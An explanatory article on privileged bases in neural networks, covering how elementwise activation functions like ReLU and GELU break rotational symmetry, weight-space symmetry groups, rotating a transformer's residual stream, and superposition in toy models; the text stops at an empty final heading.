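# How activation functions and architecture give a neural network a privileged basis

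## What a privileged basis is

In a neural network, a privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions in the same space. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. Researchers who study the lists of numbers inside a language model have to decide whether to examine the numbers one at a time or in combinations. If the coordinate axes are arbitrary, a single number deserves no more attention than a random mixture of all of them.

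### Activations, axes and rotations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a fixed function to the result. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. A list of n activations is a vector, or a point in an n-dimensional space called the activation space.

A basis is a set of n axes that gives every vector in the space exactly one set of coordinates. Activations come with a basis because the computer stores one number per unit. The axes of this basis are the native axes, and the first of them is the vector (1, 0, 0, …). Any vector of length 1 counts as a direction, including one that combines all the units, so each native axis is only one of infinitely many directions.

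A rotation turns a space around its origin and preserves all lengths and angles. It can be written as a matrix R whose transpose undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity. For example, if a layer has two units with activations (3, −1), a 45-degree rotation moves this point to about (2.83, 1.41). Each new coordinate mixes both old ones, but no information is lost, since rotating back recovers (3, −1). Whether a network could work just as well with the rotated activations depends on the operations it applies to them next.

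### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token from the ones before it. For a sense of scale, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Meta, 2026) gives the dimensions of a recent open model.

For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 6,656 coordinates in Muse Glimmer. The vector starts as the token's column in a 6,656 × 202,048 embedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each of the 52 layers then multiplies the vector by a matrix, computes something from the product, and adds the result back to the vector. At the end, a 202,048 × 6,656 unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score for every possible next token.

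Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's residual vector by three 128 × 6,656 matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with 128 numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The head uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, and a 6,656 × 128 matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. Muse Glimmer has 32 query heads in each layer, which share two sets of keys and values.

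The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. A plain MLP has a matrix that maps the residual vector up to a wider hidden layer, a nonlinear activation function, and a matrix that maps back down. The simplest activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; GELU is a smooth variant. Both are elementwise, meaning they act on each coordinate separately. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer after the activation function. Muse Glimmer's hidden layer has 19,968 neurons, and its MLP uses a gated variant called SwiGLU, with two matrices that map up (19,968 × 6,656 each) and one that maps down. SwiGLU passes the output of one upward matrix through a nonlinearity, then multiplies it elementwise by the output of the other.

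Finally, normalization rescales the residual vector before it enters attention and the MLP, which keeps its coordinates at a steady size. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates. The older LayerNorm also subtracts their average and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale.

### Word embeddings and neurons

Word embeddings are the clearest example of vectors whose axes mean nothing. This older technique assigns each word a vector based on the contexts it appears in across a large body of text. Some directions among these vectors are meaningful. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The individual coordinates are not meaningful, and Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) explain why in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. Suppose the word vectors are the columns of a matrix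 V, and a second set of vectors, which represent the contexts, are the rows of a matrix U. Common methods (word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis) train on a score that depends on U and V only through their product UV. For any invertible matrix C, replacing V with CV and U with UC⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, but it can change every coordinate of every word vector. The training score doesn't favor any of these solutions over the others, so there is little point in asking what coordinate 17 of an embedding stands for. People who study embeddings instead construct directions, for instance by subtracting "man" from "woman".

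An activation function removes this freedom. ReLU maps the vector (3, −1) from the earlier example to (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, to (2.83, 1.41), ReLU leaves it unchanged because both numbers are positive, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). ReLU bends where a native coordinate crosses zero, and changing the axes moves the bend. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) bases a theorem on these bends, which a linear map between two networks cannot remove.

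### Where the term comes from

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) brought the term "privileged basis" into the study of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They observed that every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through linear maps, so one could rotate the stream and all the matrices that touch it without changing the model's behavior. The residual stream therefore has no privileged basis. In an appendix, they defined a basis as privileged when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". They also classified each vector in a transformer by whether it has a privileged basis. The table gives their classification next to the corresponding sizes in Muse Glimmer.

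| Vector | Coordinates in Muse Glimmer | Privileged basis, according to Elhage and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity (a 1 in one position, 0 elsewhere) | 202,048 | yes |
| Residual stream | 6,656 | no |
| Query, key or value of one head | 128 | no |
| Attention pattern, for one token | one per token it can attend to | yes |
| MLP hidden layer | 19,968 | yes |
| MLP output | 6,656 | no |
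| Scores for the next token | 202,048 | yes |

They had plain GELU layers in mind, and a gated layer such as Muse Glimmer's needs a separate argument. Still, the difference between the hidden layer and the output of the same MLP has had practical consequences. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that suffice to reproduce a behavior. The behavior they studied was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The researchers hypothesize that this is because only the hidden units have a privileged basis.

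A "feature", as the 2021 definition uses the word, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Python code". Researchers usually take a feature to correspond to a direction in activation space. Features often don't line up with individual neurons, so a network can't always be understood one neuron at a time. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. A layer with n neurons has only n native axes, so if it holds more than n features, some of them must lie along other directions.

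*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published three months later by many of the same people, contains the account most later work relies on. In this account, an activation function "breaks the symmetry" between directions, which encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. A privileged basis pulls features toward the neurons and superposition pushes them away, so the outcome depends on which is stronger. *Toy Models of Superposition* also reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, and holds that asking whether a single coordinate is interpretable makes sense only in such a basis.

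The emphasis of the definition shifted between 2021 and 2026. The original wording is a prediction about training, that features will tend to align with the axes. Arora and colleagues credit the 2021 paper with the idea but add the mechanism, that the architecture applies transformations which are not invariant under rotation. This is a property of the network's function, so one can check it without training anything. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, distinguishes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* between an interpretable basis, whose directions match features that people can understand, and a privileged basis, which a researcher can pick out in advance from the architecture. Nanda also treats privilege as a matter of degree, because floating-point arithmetic and the Adam training algorithm both slightly favor the native axes, even where the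 architecture does not.

### The rotation test

To test whether a network's architecture gives a layer a privileged basis, one can rotate the layer, adjust the neighboring weights to compensate, and check whether the network still computes the same output for every input.

Suppose a matrix A produces the layer's vector from an input x, and a matrix B maps it to the output. We can rotate the vector by replacing A with RA and B with BRᵀ, where R is a rotation. If nothing happens between the two matrices, the output is BRᵀRAx, which equals BAx, so the rotation doesn't change it. If a function f acts between them, the output becomes BRᵀf(RAx). This matches the original output for every B only if f is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating its input gives the same result as rotating its output. ReLU is not rotation-equivariant, as the two-unit example showed. Choosing a different B for the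 rotated layer doesn't help, because the original and rotated layers bend along different lines.

The rotation in this test has to mix coordinates, because renumbering the neurons along with their weights never changes what a layer computes. *Softmax Linear Units* and *Toy Models of Superposition* both explain the idea with an arbitrary invertible matrix and its inverse, which also works for a word embedding. The test uses rotations because normalization in a transformer divides the residual vector by its size. Rotations preserve that size, but invertible matrices in general do not.

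Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, carried out the test on a trained model. They replaced LayerNorm, which depends weakly on the choice of axes, with a version of RMSNorm that does not. They then drew a random rotation and multiplied every matrix that touches the residual stream by it or by its transpose. The model's test loss, a measure of its prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation. The average increase was much smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random starting weights. Rounding error accounts for this increase, so the model's residual stream passes the test in practice as well as in theory.

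### Three claims under one name

People who call a basis privileged may mean that the architecture doesn't let the weights compensate for a rotation of the activations. They may mean that a trained network's activations have different statistics along the native axes than along random directions. Or they may mean that a person can say what an individual axis represents. Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

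A layer's architecture can give it a privileged basis before any training. The weight matrix A of an untrained layer is usually filled with independent Gaussian draws, so for any rotation R, RA is exactly as likely as A. The distribution of the vector entering the ReLU therefore doesn't single out the neuron axes, and each neuron matches a random pattern that no one could name. The layer still fails the rotation test. The ReLU's output does have a special statistic, since every coordinate is zero or positive, but the function imposes this whatever the weights are. Training may then give the neurons recognizable meanings, or it may produce a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

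It is also easy to construct a basis that has only special statistics. Imagine a residual stream of 6,656 coordinates in which the seventh equals 20 for every token. That axis stands out, since in a randomly rotated version the same 20 would typically add only about 0.25 to each coordinate. But a number that never changes carries no information about the text, and the surrounding matrices could be adjusted to compensate for the rotation. Real models also have axes with unusual statistics. In a transformer of 200 million parameters, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah counted the coordinates of the residual stream that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value on a test batch, and found 20 to 60 of them, out of 1,280, in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and equals 3 for a bell curve. It was far above 3 along the native axes and almost exactly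 3 after a random rotation. Since the architecture allows any rotation, this privilege came from training. They suspected the Adam optimizer was the cause but did not claim to have proved it.

As Nanda describes, a basis can be interpretable without being privileged. A made-up word embedding might have two coordinates, the first giving the size of the thing a word names and the second how dangerous it is. If the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, the cloud of words is round. Someone who saw the points without the words could not find the axes, and the matrices around the embedding would absorb any rotation. Both axes have a plain meaning, but retraining the model could put size and danger along quite different directions.

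Trained language models fall somewhere between these constructed cases. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the residual streams of 12 models. They also separate two senses of privilege: an axis may recur across independently trained systems, or it may match a property that a person can name. To test the second sense, they found the unit that correlated best with each of several linguistic targets, such as grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is. They checked the correlation on new examples, then repeated the procedure after a random rotation. The native axes did better than the randomly rotated ones by 0.018 to 0.054 in correlation, depending on the target, but a rotation chosen to maximize the match did far better than the native axes. The native axes of the residual stream therefore have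 a small but real advantage, though the architecture gives little reason to expect one. In comparisons between models trained from different random starting points, the native axes' advantage was close to zero before training and grew during it. They note that an axis with such an advantage can still be polysemantic, because it only has to carry more of the relevant information than a random direction does.

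## Which changes of weights leave a layer's function unchanged

A weight-space symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. The rotation test checks whether rotating a layer and compensating in its neighbors is such a symmetry. Finding all the symmetries a layer allows takes only a little more algebra, and it shows how much choice of axes each activation function leaves open.

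### Two matrices with nothing between them

Suppose a matrix W₁ maps the input x to n hidden numbers, and a matrix W₂ maps these to the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible n × n matrix A, we can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ without changing the output. If the first layer adds a bias b (a learned constant vector), we also replace b with Ab to keep the output the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) use this as the first example in their survey of weight-space symmetries, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

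The changes of weights that leave a layer's function unchanged form a group, meaning that combining two of them, or undoing one, gives another change in the set. For a hidden layer with no activation function, this group contains every invertible matrix. The layer's hidden axes are therefore arbitrary, and so are the lengths of hidden vectors and the angles between them.

### What an activation function allows

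Now place an elementwise function σ between the matrices, so that the layer computes W₂σ(z) with z = W₁x + b. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and b with Ab means that σ receives Az instead of z. The next matrix can correct for this if there is an invertible matrix B with

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

Suppose we change the input of the activation function σ from z to Az, where A is an invertible matrix, and there is an invertible matrix B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. If we also replace the next weight matrix W₂ with W₂B⁻¹, the output stays the same, because W₂B⁻¹σ(Az) = W₂B⁻¹Bσ(z) = W₂σ(z). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of matrices A that have such a B the intertwiner group of σ. They prove that each hidden layer in a deep network can use its own A from this group without changing the network's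 output, as long as the next layer's weights are adjusted to match.

They also prove that the group is small. Their argument covers any σ that is neither constant nor linear and that has a derivative everywhere except at a finite number of points. Write a_ij and b_ij for the entries of A and B. Differentiating the i-th coordinate of the condition with respect to z_j gives

σ′((Az)_i) · a_ij = b_ij · σ′(z_j).

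Suppose row i of A had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. If we fix z_j at a value where σ′ is not zero and vary only z_k, the right side stays constant. But the left side changes, because (Az)_i runs through all the real numbers and σ′ is not constant when σ is not linear. So no row can have two nonzero entries. Since A is invertible, each row has exactly one, and these entries are in different columns. A can therefore only reorder the units and scale each one. A rotation that mixes two units has a row with two nonzero entries, so it is ruled out for every σ of this kind.

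For a single unit, we still need to determine which numbers λ have a number μ such that σ(λx) = μσ(x) for all x.

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by any positive λ multiplies its output by λ. This doesn't hold for negative λ, which swaps the inputs that ReLU sets to zero with the ones it passes through. The symmetries of a ReLU layer are therefore permutations of the units and positive rescalings.

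GELU is the function xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The condition requires Φ(λx)/Φ(x) to be the same for all x. If λ were negative, the numerator would fall as the denominator rises, so λ must be positive. Both Φ(λx) and Φ(x) then approach 1 as x grows, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and λ = 1. This leaves only permutations. Rescaling is only a rough approximation, even though GELU resembles ReLU for large inputs. Godfrey and colleagues estimated that, for bell-curve inputs and large λ, the typical gap between GELU(λx) and λGELU(x) is about 0.127λ, which is around a fifth of the typical size of λGELU(x), about 0.65λ.

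Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the layer's function unchanged. No other rescaling works. If tanh(λx) = μ tanh(x) for all x, with λ nonzero, then μ must be 1 or −1 because both tanh(λx) and tanh(x) level off at 1 or −1. Comparing the slopes at zero then gives λ = μ.

The table combines the groups that Godfrey and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues list.

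| Function | Allowed changes A | Matching matrix B | Can it absorb a rotation that mixes units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | any invertible matrix | A | yes |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | permutations and positive rescalings | A | no |
| GELU | permutations | A | no |
| Sigmoid | permutations | A | no |
| tanh | permutations and sign flips | A | no |
| Bell curve, exp(−x²/2) | permutations and sign flips | A without its minus signs | no |
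| Power, xᵈ with d ≥ 2 | permutations and nonzero rescalings | A with each entry raised to the power d | no |
| Radial, f(‖z‖)z | all rotations | A | yes |

The radial function in the last row multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length. It is nonlinear but allows every rotation, so nonlinearity alone doesn't give a layer a privileged basis. The axes become special when the function acts on each coordinate separately.

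For ReLU, one can also recover the axes from the group. Rescaling the first unit by 2, 3 and 4 sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1), which all point in different directions, but it leaves the direction (1, 0) unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the axes and their negatives are the only directions that the group moves to finitely many places, and they suggest this as a possible justification for studying individual neurons. The proof relies on rescaling, so it doesn't carry over to GELU, where units can be swapped but not rescaled, and swapping two units also leaves (1, 1) in place. However, a GELU layer's function determines both the axes, up to their order, and the scale of each unit. In a ReLU layer the scales are arbitrary, so if one neuron has an activation of 5 and another has 3, one can't tell which matters more without looking at the weights that read them.

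### A rotation by 45 degrees

In a layer with two ReLU units, the input z = (1, −1) behaves like (3, −1) in the earlier example. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). Applying ReLU without the rotation gives (1, 0).

No matrix applied after the ReLU can undo the effect of the rotation for every input, though a matrix other than the reverse rotation can do so for a few. The inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotate to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The matrix with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.71) maps these to (1, 0) and (1, 1), the outputs of the unrotated layer. But the inputs (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) rotate to (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU maps both to (0, 0). The unrotated layer maps them to (0, 1) and (0, 0). After the rotation, the rest of the network receives the same values for both inputs, so it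 gives them the same output whatever its weights.

A rotation by 90 degrees is a special case because it only swaps the two units and flips one sign, mapping (z₁, z₂) to (−z₂, z₁). It can leave a tanh layer's function unchanged, but not a ReLU layer's, because of the sign flip.

Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer image classifier to about 87% accuracy on small photographs in ten classes, then multiplied the weights of one layer by either a random member of the ReLU group or a random rotation. They froze that layer and everything before it, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy fell much less with members of the ReLU group than with rotations. The algebra already guarantees that compensating weights exist for members of the ReLU group, so that result mainly shows that training can find them. The result for rotations is more informative,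 because retraining all the later layers, not only the next matrix, still did not make up for the rotation.

### Changes outside these lists

The intertwiner group contains the changes that work for any values of the weights, but a particular network can allow others. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives two examples. If a ReLU unit never fires on any input in the domain, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two hidden units are identical, their outgoing weights can change as long as the sum stays the same, so weights of 3 and 1 work as well as 2 and 2. More changes are possible when a group of ReLU units stays positive for every input the network receives. The data never reaches the bends in their activation functions, so the units behave like a linear layer and their axes are not special. With suitable biases, the neighboring weight matrices can then compensate for a rotation of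 the units.

Some changes preserve the output only on a given set of inputs, like the matrix that restored the output on two inputs in the 45-degree example. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) constructs many such changes for a hidden layer with more units than there are inputs in the batch. With k inputs, the method chooses k units whose activations on those inputs form an invertible matrix. The weights of any other unit can then change freely, because the outgoing weights of the k chosen units can compensate exactly. The construction is of little use for a whole training set, since a language model has thousands of units per layer and trains on billions of tokens or more. But it shows that agreement on a handful of test inputs is weak evidence that two layers compute the same function.

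The same 2026 work notes that ReLU networks have function-preserving weight changes beyond permutation and rescaling, and that no complete list of such changes is known for most architectures other than tanh networks. The negative result for rotations still holds because it follows from the derivation above. But a network may have symmetries that are missing from the known lists.

### Rotating the residual stream

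The residual stream is different because no activation function acts on it directly. Let h be the residual vector of one token, and R a rotation. The following changes replace h with Rh everywhere in a transformer, while keeping the model's output the same:

1. Replace the embedding matrix E with RE, so the stream starts out rotated.
2. Replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ. It now computes WRᵀRh, which equals Wh.
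3. Replace each matrix O that writes to the stream with RO. If the layer wrote Ou before, it now writes ROu, and the sum is Rh + ROu = R(h + Ou).
4. Replace the unembedding matrix U with URᵀ. The scores for the next token are URᵀRh, which equals Uh.

The matrices that read from the stream undo the rotation before any nonlinearity acts, so the queries, keys, values and MLP hidden units do not change. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, gives the same rules for reading and writing and extends them to biases. A bias added to what a layer reads stays the same, and one added to what it writes rotates with the stream.

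van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives the argument for each weight matrix in turn, starting with a separate transformation for every one. The requirement that the output stay the same then eliminates most of these choices. The residual connections (the additions in step 3) force every layer to use the same R, since Rh + SOu is not a rotated version of h + Ou if S is a different rotation. The MLP's activation function rules out arbitrary changes of the hidden layer. What survives is a single rotation for the whole model, together with some freedom inside the attention heads. For GPT-2, whose stream has 768 coordinates, van Nierop's formula gives 293,761 free parameters for the rotation, each one a direction in which the weights can move without changing any prediction.

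The argument requires that every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream can change, and that normalization commutes with the rotation, so that normalizing Rh gives R times the normalized h. Dividing by the root-mean-square of the coordinates commutes with rotations, but multiplying each coordinate by its own learned gain generally doesn't. van Nierop's derivation assumes that the normalized vector rotates with the stream. Sweeney shows that if an RMSNorm model keeps its gains as separate parameters, usually only reordering coordinates and flipping their signs leaves the function unchanged, and that merging the gains into the matrices that follow makes all rotations possible again.

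Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, describe a symmetry group for a complete language model, keeping the gains and shifts of the normalization layers as separate parameters. The group permutes the residual coordinates in the same way in every layer, and the unembedding undoes this permutation. The hidden neurons can be permuted differently in each MLP because they are used only inside that MLP. The paper notes that this is not the largest possible symmetry group.

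### When the unembedding cannot rotate

Freezing the unembedding U violates the first condition, so only a rotation R with URᵀ = U keeps the scores the same. A typical unembedding has tens of thousands of rows and fewer than ten thousand columns. If those rows span the whole space, R must be the identity. The unembedding then gives the residual stream a fixed set of reference directions, which are the directions of the vocabulary tokens rather than the native axes.

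In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer transformers with 125 million parameters and inserted a fixed rotation into the residual stream halfway through the network. If the surrounding weights could fully absorb this rotation, it would not change what the model can compute. Oskin says the "tied frozen unembedding" and the gains in normalization each prevent this.

Tying means that the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so U = Eᵀ. Tying alone still allows the whole stream to be rotated, because the transpose of RE is EᵀRᵀ, and the two changed matrices still match. A rotation inserted between layers is harder to absorb. The layers before it would have to use a rotated version of the later layers' axes, which would require changing the embedding but not the unembedding. A single shared matrix can't do this, even if it is trainable.

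Oskin compared a dense inserted rotation, which mixes all 768 coordinates, with a sparse one, which turns neighboring pairs by 90 degrees and so only reorders coordinates and flips signs. On an ordinary trained model, he looked for the scale and shift of each coordinate that best undid the insertion's effect on normalization. The remaining relative error was 0.05 for the sparse rotation and 0.34 for the dense one.

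Oskin inserted the rotations as part of a larger experiment. He had found that the first layers of ordinary models write mostly at right angles to the directions that the unembedding reads, and that the last layers add the answer along those directions. He then added a training penalty for departing from a sharp version of this pattern, in which the switch between the two comes halfway through the model. With the penalty alone, 2 of 8 training runs produced a usable model. With a dense rotation added at the switch, 7 of 8 runs did, and with a sparse rotation, 9 of 9 did. Ordinary training without the penalty succeeded in 5 of 9 runs, so the setup is unstable even without it. The successful models with inserted rotations predicted text about as well as ordinary ones. There were enough runs to distinguish 2 of 8 from 9 of 9, but not to establish smaller differences, as Oskin acknowledges.

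### What the symmetries leave to training

If a layer allows a change of basis, its function doesn't determine which basis the trained network will have, but training may still favor one. Godfrey and colleagues leave such effects out of their analysis and mention weight decay as an example. Weight decay shrinks all weights, which acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of their squares. Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming weights form a vector of length 1 and its outgoing weights a vector of length 4, so the sum of squares is 17. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones reduces the sum to 8 without changing the function. Weight decay therefore pushes each neuron toward one particular scale, even though every positive scale gives the same function.

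Rotating a weight matrix doesn't change the sum of its squared entries, so weight decay penalizes all rotated versions of a layer equally. In a linear layer, it narrows the free choice of basis from any invertible matrix to rotations. If a network's native axes still end up special, as they did in the residual streams that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured, something else in training must be the cause.

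Oskin's ordinary models show that separately trained models can use very different directions for the same concepts. He took two models trained from different random seeds and rotated one so that their unembeddings matched as well as possible. In the middle layers, the directions that the two models use for the same concepts were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about what one would expect from unrelated directions. The same comparison within one model gave about 20 degrees.

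Oskin reads this as a free choice of basis, but the exact symmetry explains it only in part. A transformer has one rotation for all its layers, and matching the unembeddings would fix that rotation if the scores depended strongly on every direction. Some directions barely affect the scores, though, and rotating those among themselves changes the unembedding very little. The other matrices can compensate for the rotation. The middle layers work mostly in such directions, which may account for some of the mismatch. The two models may also compute their predictions in different ways, and the angle between their concepts can't distinguish between these explanations.

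In another experiment, Oskin chose a random basis before training and added a penalty on correlations between the coordinates of the first six layers' activations in that basis. He kept the inserted rotation and the penalty from the earlier runs. Seven of eight runs succeeded. Correlations, measured by summing their squares, were 3 to 28 times weaker in the chosen basis than in comparison bases. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. Training can thus settle on an arbitrary basis with little increase in perplexity when the objective selects that basis. However, the new penalty controls only which directions are uncorrelated, so a model can satisfy it without placing a single recognizable concept along a chosen axis.

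## Why ReLU and GELU favour features aligned with single neurons

The rotation test shows that a ReLU layer treats its axes differently from other directions, but not why training would put features on those axes. Training lowers a loss, so it favours features on the axes only if they give a lower loss than features in other directions.

### Two features in two neurons

Suppose an image network has a layer of two ReLU neurons that represents two features, fur and wheels, whose strengths x₁ and x₂ are never negative. If the weights give fur the direction (1, 0) and wheels the direction (0, 1), the first neuron receives x₁ and the second receives x₂. ReLU leaves both values unchanged because neither is negative, so the next layer can read each feature from its own neuron.

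If fur instead has the direction (1, 1)/√2 and wheels the direction (1, −1)/√2, the two directions are still at right angles. At strength 1, fur alone gives about (0.71, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Wheels alone give about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). These two outputs add up to about (1.41, 0.71). But if the image contains both fur and wheels, the neurons receive and output about (1.41, 0). The second neuron is at 0 instead of 0.71, so the effect of one feature on the output depends on whether the other is present. Researchers call this interference.

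The layer also loses information, as in the earlier 45-degree example. It outputs (0.71, 0) both for wheels at strength 1 and for fur and wheels together at strength 0.5 each.

If the feature directions are 10 degrees from the neuron axes, wheels alone give activations of (−0.17, 0.98), and ReLU removes only the −0.17. The error shrinks steadily as the directions approach the axes, so gradient descent can reduce it by aligning them.

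The argument extends to any number of neurons. ReLU preserves a feature's direction only if the direction has no negative coordinates. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of terms that are zero or positive, so they can be at right angles only if no neuron has a nonzero coordinate in both. In a layer of n neurons, n directions that have no negative coordinates and are all at right angles to each other must be the n axes. If there are fewer features than neurons, a feature can be spread over several neurons, but each neuron still responds to at most one feature.

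Directions that are not at right angles can also pass through ReLU unchanged, such as (1, 0) for fur and (0.71, 0.71) for wheels. The next matrix can separate these two features with the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1.41), whose squared entries add up to 4. If the features lie along the axes instead, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough and the sum is only 2, so weight decay favours the axes. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves a related theorem, with a penalty on activity, for nonnegative neurons that are linear in a set of hidden factors. If the neurons must still predict the data accurately, their average squared activity is lowest when each neuron responds to at most one factor. A neuron that mixes factors needs a larger bias to stay above zero, which raises its activity.

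A bias can also remove the incentive, since neurons that stay positive for every input behave linearly. In the diagonal example, a bias of 1 on the second neuron is enough for strengths up to 1. The incentive therefore depends on the layer using the bend. For example, |x₁| bends at x₁ = 0 for every x₂, but a neuron that receives x₁ + 0.3x₂ bends elsewhere whenever x₂ is not zero, so a network that computes |x₁| does better with neurons that receive x₁ alone.

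### What GELU changes

GELU bends gradually, and its output for negative inputs is slightly below zero, with a minimum of −0.17 at an input near −0.75. Features on the axes still don't interfere, because each neuron receives only one of them and GELU(0) is 0. On the diagonals, fur alone gives (0.54, 0.54) and wheels alone give (0.54, −0.17). These outputs add up to (1.08, 0.37), but the output when both features are present is (1.30, 0). The difference between these two vectors is 33% as long as the joint output, compared with 50% for ReLU.

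GELU's small negative outputs also preserve some information. Wheels at strength 1 and both features at strength 0.5 had the same ReLU output, but GELU gives (0.54, −0.17) for the first and (0.54, 0) for the second. A later layer can separate them, though only by a small difference. For strongly negative inputs, GELU's output is almost exactly zero, so this information is lost.

For ReLU, the mismatch is 50% at every strength, because doubling the input doubles the output. For GELU, it falls from 50% at strength 10 to 7% at strength 0.1, because GELU is close to the straight line x/2 near zero. A GELU layer whose activations stay small therefore favours the neuron axes only weakly. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) reports that GELU networks with as many as 10,000 hidden units, started from small weights, failed to fit 500 noisy training examples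 exactly, and gives GELU's near-linearity around zero as the likely reason.

### Sparse features share neurons

The two-neuron example has room for both features, but when features outnumber neurons, putting one on each axis leaves the rest out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied this case by training very small networks. Their network compresses a list of features x into hidden neurons h = ReLU(Wx) and is trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The features differ in importance, so an error on each one counts 0.75 times as much as an error on the one before.

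If we remove the ReLU from the hidden layer, the output depends on W only through WᵀW, so we can rotate the hidden layer without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues found the individual entries of W hard to interpret in this version. With the ReLU in place, many neurons had a nonzero weight from just one feature. The two networks differ only in the hidden activation function, so the ReLU must cause features to align with neurons.

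They then varied sparsity in a network with 10 features and 5 neurons. These small networks were hard to train well, so they trained 1,000 at each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons for 3 features | 6 |
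| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons for 5 features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons for 6 features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 5 neurons for 8 features | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | none | 5 neurons for 10 features | 10 |

When features are common, every neuron is monosemantic, meaning it responds to a single feature. As features become rarer, more neurons become polysemantic, starting with those that hold the less important features. Between 0.2 and 0.5, three features share two neurons by entering along the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which include both diagonals from the example above. ReLU turns these into (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are easy to tell apart as long as only one of the features is present.

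Rare features make sharing neurons worthwhile because, as features become rarer, the chance of a collision falls faster than the gain from storing another feature. If each feature is independently present with probability p, that gain is roughly proportional to p, while the chance that two particular features appear together is p², which is 25% at p = 0.5 and 0.16% at p = 0.04.

Sharing neurons also causes errors when a feature appears alone, but the output's bias and ReLU can remove many of them. At the highest sparsity, each of the ten features gets one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. Suppose the feature on neurons 1 and 3 is present at full strength, so both output 1. Its readout adds neurons 1 and 3 and subtracts 1, which gives the correct answer, 1. The readout for the absent feature on neurons 1 and 2 adds those two neurons and subtracts 1, which gives 0, also correct.

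The axes still matter when features share neurons, because each feature uses only a small set of them. However, the task does not benefit from the hidden ReLU, which Elhage and colleagues consider a serious weakness. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes it positive and the neurons behave linearly, as in the two-neuron example. Even without a bias, a network with enough features can approximate a bias by averaging over them.

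### Computing absolute values

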